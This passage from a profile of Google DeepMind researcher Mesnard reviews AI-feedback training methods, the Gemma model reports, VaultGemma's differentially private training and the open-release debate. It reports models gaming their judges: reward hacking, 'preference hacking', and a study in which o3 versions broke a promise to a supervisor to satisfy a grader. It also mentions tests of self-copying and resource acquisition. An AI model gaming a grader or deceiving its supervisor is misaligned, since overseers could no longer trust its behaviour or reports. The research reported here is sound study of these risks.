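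Online DPO also learned from a much larger model's judgements, while ordinary DPO learned from human ones, so fresh answers don't fully explain the difference in results. With the large PaLM 2 as judge, online DPO beat ordinary DPO 82 per cent of the time, according to another Google model, Gemini Pro. It won 47 per cent of the time with the small version as judge, and 36 per cent with the extra-small version. So fresh answers helped only when the judge was good enough. The main tests used only small models, and Guo and colleagues left open whether the results would hold for larger ones.

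### Objections to AI judges

The main objection to these methods is that a model trained on an AI judge may inherit the judge's biases, or learn to score well with the judge instead of doing the task well. Lee and colleagues warned that training could amplify a labeller's biases, and said that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment. They also found that their trained models often added stray full stops and spaces to the ends of summaries, possibly because of reward hacking, and removed these before the human evaluation.

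Munos and colleagues saw possible "preference hacking" in the version trained only against the starting model. It beat that model 94 per cent of the time but lost to every other trained model, perhaps because it had learned to exploit how the preference model compared its responses with those of one opponent.

As their main safeguard, Guo and colleagues evaluated the answers with Gemini Pro, a different judge from the one used in training. They also had people rate the answers. The human ratings are better evidence because two language models may share biases, but human raters can miss errors and tend to favour long answers.

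Another objection is that the gains from AI feedback may come from using a stronger model to judge the answers than to write the initial training examples. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) attributed almost all the improvement to this common practice. This seriously challenges results that depend on a large judge, but it applies less to the direct RLAIF dialogue test, where the judge was a copy of the starting model.

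Later work has tried to measure and correct bias in AI labels. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), a method that corrects for this bias did better than mixing AI and human labels, but worse than training on the original, unbiased data. At least one of the experiments was a simulation in which a small language model supplied the "human" labels.

The strongest recent evidence that models can learn to please a grader comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). When the grader rewards the right thing, a model that seeks a high score behaves the same as one that seeks to do the task. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task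 while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

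The study is only indirect evidence about Mesnard's papers, because it concerned automated graders of code, not language models that compare summaries, and o3 is far more capable than the models he and his colleagues trained. But it does show a weakness in their evaluations. A high win rate shows that people liked the answers, not whether the model would behave well if its judge rewarded something else.

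### Which of the methods have lasted?

AI feedback has lasted best. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it grew from a cheap source of comparisons into a general tool for evaluating models and scoring answers against written criteria, including where answers can't be checked automatically. A 2026 statistical review with the same main title treats RLAIF as one of the main extensions of RLHF but notes that it has many of the same problems.

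Nash learning has continued mainly as a research topic. Munos and several of his co-authors, though not Mesnard, followed it with *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation*. They showed that Nash-MD is equivalent to another preference method, IPO, under certain conditions, and combined the two as IPO-MD. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a more stable algorithm, Nash Prox, and used it to train language models.

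Researchers have also extended online AI feedback. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses scores from an AI judge instead of choices between two responses. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) addresses the cost of using a strong judge. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for AI safety experiments and also served as the regular judge. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gave a limited amount of written feedback to improve Haiku's judging.

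## What was his part in the Gemma models, and what is known of his present role and views?

Mesnard is the first person named on the Gemma Team's *Gemma* (March 2024), the report that introduced Google DeepMind's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Gemma models draw on the research behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, whose weights Google does not release.

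That report covers two models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. The team trained them on up to 6 trillion tokens of mostly English text, then fine-tuned them using example answers and RLHF. The team also used a larger language model to compare answers, which helped them choose training data, tune settings and limit reward hacking. When people compared the larger Gemma model with a similar open-weight model from the French company Mistral, Gemma had a win rate of 52 per cent on general instructions and 58 per cent on safety prompts.

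The contributions section lists Mesnard first among 12 core contributors but does not explain the order. The list isn't alphabetical, unlike the longer list of other contributors below it, so the order probably means something. In machine learning, first place usually goes to the person who did the most work. This suggests that Mesnard was a main contributor, but five other people are titled lead or technical lead, so he probably did not run the project. Nothing shows which part of the work he did. He may have worked on RLHF, which would fit his papers on preferences, but this is a guess.

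### His place on the later models

Mesnard is also listed on seven later Gemma reports. His positions in the table come from the contributor lists in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues' *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues' *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (2025). For the other three reports, they come from the author order on dblp.

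| Model | Date of report | Purpose | Mesnard's listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | March 2024 | Text | First of 12 core contributors |
| RecurrentGemma | April 2024 | Text, with a more efficient design | 17th author |
| Gemma 2 | August 2024 | Text | Seventh core contributor, not one of the four marked as equal |
| PaliGemma 2 | December 2024 | Images and text | 15th of 18 authors |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Images and text | 11th of 16 core contributors marked as co-first authors |
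| MedGemma | July 2025 | Medicine | Contributor, not core |
| EmbeddingGemma | September 2025 | Turning text into numbers for search and comparison | Near the end of 89 authors |
| VaultGemma | October 2025 | Text, trained with differential privacy | Second of 13 core contributors |

Some of these credits probably recognise earlier work. MedGemma builds on Gemma 3 and lists all 16 of Gemma 3's co-first authors as contributors, in the same order. They were most likely credited for the underlying model, not for medical research. RecurrentGemma lists nine core contributors to the first Gemma, again in their original order, and Mesnard is the first of the nine.

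### VaultGemma and differential privacy

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can include personal information. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can probe it for such passages as often as they like. Differential privacy reduces this risk by mathematically limiting how much any one training example can affect the model. Developers often apply it only during fine-tuning, which does not protect the much larger body of text used earlier. For VaultGemma, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues applied it to all of pretraining, the first and longest stage. The model has 1 billion weights and was, at its release, the largest open-weight model trained this way.

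Mesnard's earlier papers don't deal with privacy. VaultGemma builds on a 2025 study of how privately trained models improve with size and computing power. Mesnard did not co-write that study, but all 12 people who did also worked on VaultGemma. He may have contributed his experience of training Gemma models, but the VaultGemma report does not describe individual roles.

The training method is a modified form of gradient descent. Each update has four steps:

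1. **Sample.** Draw a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. **Clip.** Compute the gradient for each sequence separately. If its length is above a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit.
3. **Add noise.** Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every component of the sum. The typical size of the noise is 0.61 times the clipping limit.
4. **Update.** Divide by the batch size and use the result to change the weights.

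Suppose the limit is 1 and a sequence with someone's phone number produces a gradient of length 20. Clipping reduces its length to 1, so the sequence can't affect the weights more than any other sequence at the limit. The noise then helps to hide whether it was in the batch. The model can still learn what many sequences have in common, because their gradients point in similar directions and add up, while the amount of noise stays the same however large the batch is. This is why private training needs such large batches. To make them feasible, the team cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the first Gemma.

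Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the announcement *VaultGemma*, explained that the noise makes training less stable and changes the usual rules for predicting a model's performance. The team therefore worked out new rules from smaller experiments. For each combination of model size and noise level, they tried seven learning rates and estimated the best one from a curve through the results. They also ran training for five different lengths and fitted the formula

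L = E + A/T^α

where L is the model's prediction error, T is the number of updates, and E, A and α are constants estimated from the runs. E is the error that would remain after unlimited training. The final model's error was within 1 per cent of the prediction.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee compares two training runs, one with a given sequence in the data and one with that sequence blanked out. For any possible result of training,

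P(result with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is about 1 in 9 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a one-in-a-million chance when the sequence is left out of the training data has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance when it is included. The real effect may be much smaller.

The limit applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a fact. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Under the standard rule for groups, five copies of a sequence raise ε from 2 to 10 and the factor from 7.4 to about 22,000, which is very little protection.

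To test memorisation, the team took about 1 million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10 per cent of the text differed. They detected neither in VaultGemma, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* by choosing harder cases. They used about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 per cent for a Llama model of similar size and 10.9 per cent for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent.

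The two results are compatible. A random sample contains mostly text that appears once, which the guarantee protects best, while Diwan and colleagues chose repeated text. They accepted that their findings did not break the guarantee. Their comparison is imperfect, because the Gemma 2 model is twice as large and larger models tend to memorise more. But their test is more relevant than the original one to someone worried about a phone number that appears on many web pages.

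### The cost in performance

The team compared VaultGemma with the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The figures are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
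| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is a fair summary, though VaultGemma did clearly worse than GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Its largest loss compared with Gemma 3 was in general knowledge, which makes sense because the training method treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

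*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence of this loss. In text about AI, VaultGemma's factual accuracy score averaged 43 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for Gemma 3 and 28 per cent for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 40 per cent, Gemma 3 50 per cent and GPT-2 39 per cent. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

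### His present role

The VaultGemma report of October 2025 is the latest dated evidence of Mesnard's work at Google. It lists the team's affiliations as Google Research and Google DeepMind, but doesn't give his individually. His dblp publication list, updated on 28 December 2025, has nothing later.

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, does not list him as a core contributor or a contributor. His absence is noticeable because 14 of the 16 co-first authors of Gemma 3, including Ferret, are core contributors to Gemma 4. It does not show that he left the company, since he may have been working on something else there. Neither he nor any other Gemma 3 co-first author is listed in Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues' *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

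The only source for Mesnard's current job title is the directory LLMpeople, whose April 2026 profile calls him a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in Zurich. The profile cites his personal website, so the title may come from him. But the directory contains serious mistakes. Its *Gemma 2* page describes Thomas B. Brown as a Google DeepMind scientist connected with that report, which names him only in its references. Web searches for Mesnard's name turned up no news of a move. He may well still be at Google DeepMind, but nothing reliable confirms his role after October 2025.

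### Views on AI risk and open release

The same searches found no talk, interview or post in which Mesnard discusses AI risk, safety or open release, but they were not exhaustive. He may have written about these subjects on his website or X account. The Gemma reports set out the team's position on open release, but his name on them is weak evidence of his own view.

In the first report, the team called responsible release "critical for improving the safety of frontier models". They reasoned that outside researchers need access to a model to test it thoroughly and study how it works inside. The team released two versions of each model, one without fine-tuning and one with it, so researchers could also examine what the fine-tuning had changed. They also expected open models to lower costs for small companies and independent developers.

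The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that once people have downloaded them, the developer can't withdraw the model or add a filter to every copy if someone finds a dangerous use. The Gemma team acknowledged that the release was irreversible and that they could not stop people from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes, even though the terms of use forbid it.

They replied that more capable systems were already available, so Gemma would have a "negligible effect" on the overall risk, and that the benefits outweighed that risk. They had also filtered the training data and tested the models for safety before release. They said they might consider longer testing, staggered releases or other forms of access for more capable models in future.

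This is a reasonable defence of a small model in 2024, but it addresses only how much risk one release adds. Any developer behind the leaders can make the same argument, so it doesn't limit the combined risk of many releases. It also depends on knowing before release what a model can do, and later fine-tuning may bring out new abilities.

The team tested Gemma 2 for some dangerous abilities. Its largest version solved 34 of 76 relatively easy hacking challenges, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and failed all ten tests of whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. The team ran fewer tests on Gemma 3, reasoning that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about a weaker one. In both reports, the team said it had not been told of any malicious use. This is weak evidence that there was none, because people can run downloaded models in private.

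The Gemma 4 team still supported openness and promised to release models only when the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks", but their discussion of risk dropped the claim of a negligible effect. They could still have made a similar case, since in June 2026 several much larger open-weight models ranked above the best Gemma 4 model on Arena, a public leaderboard based on blind human comparisons.
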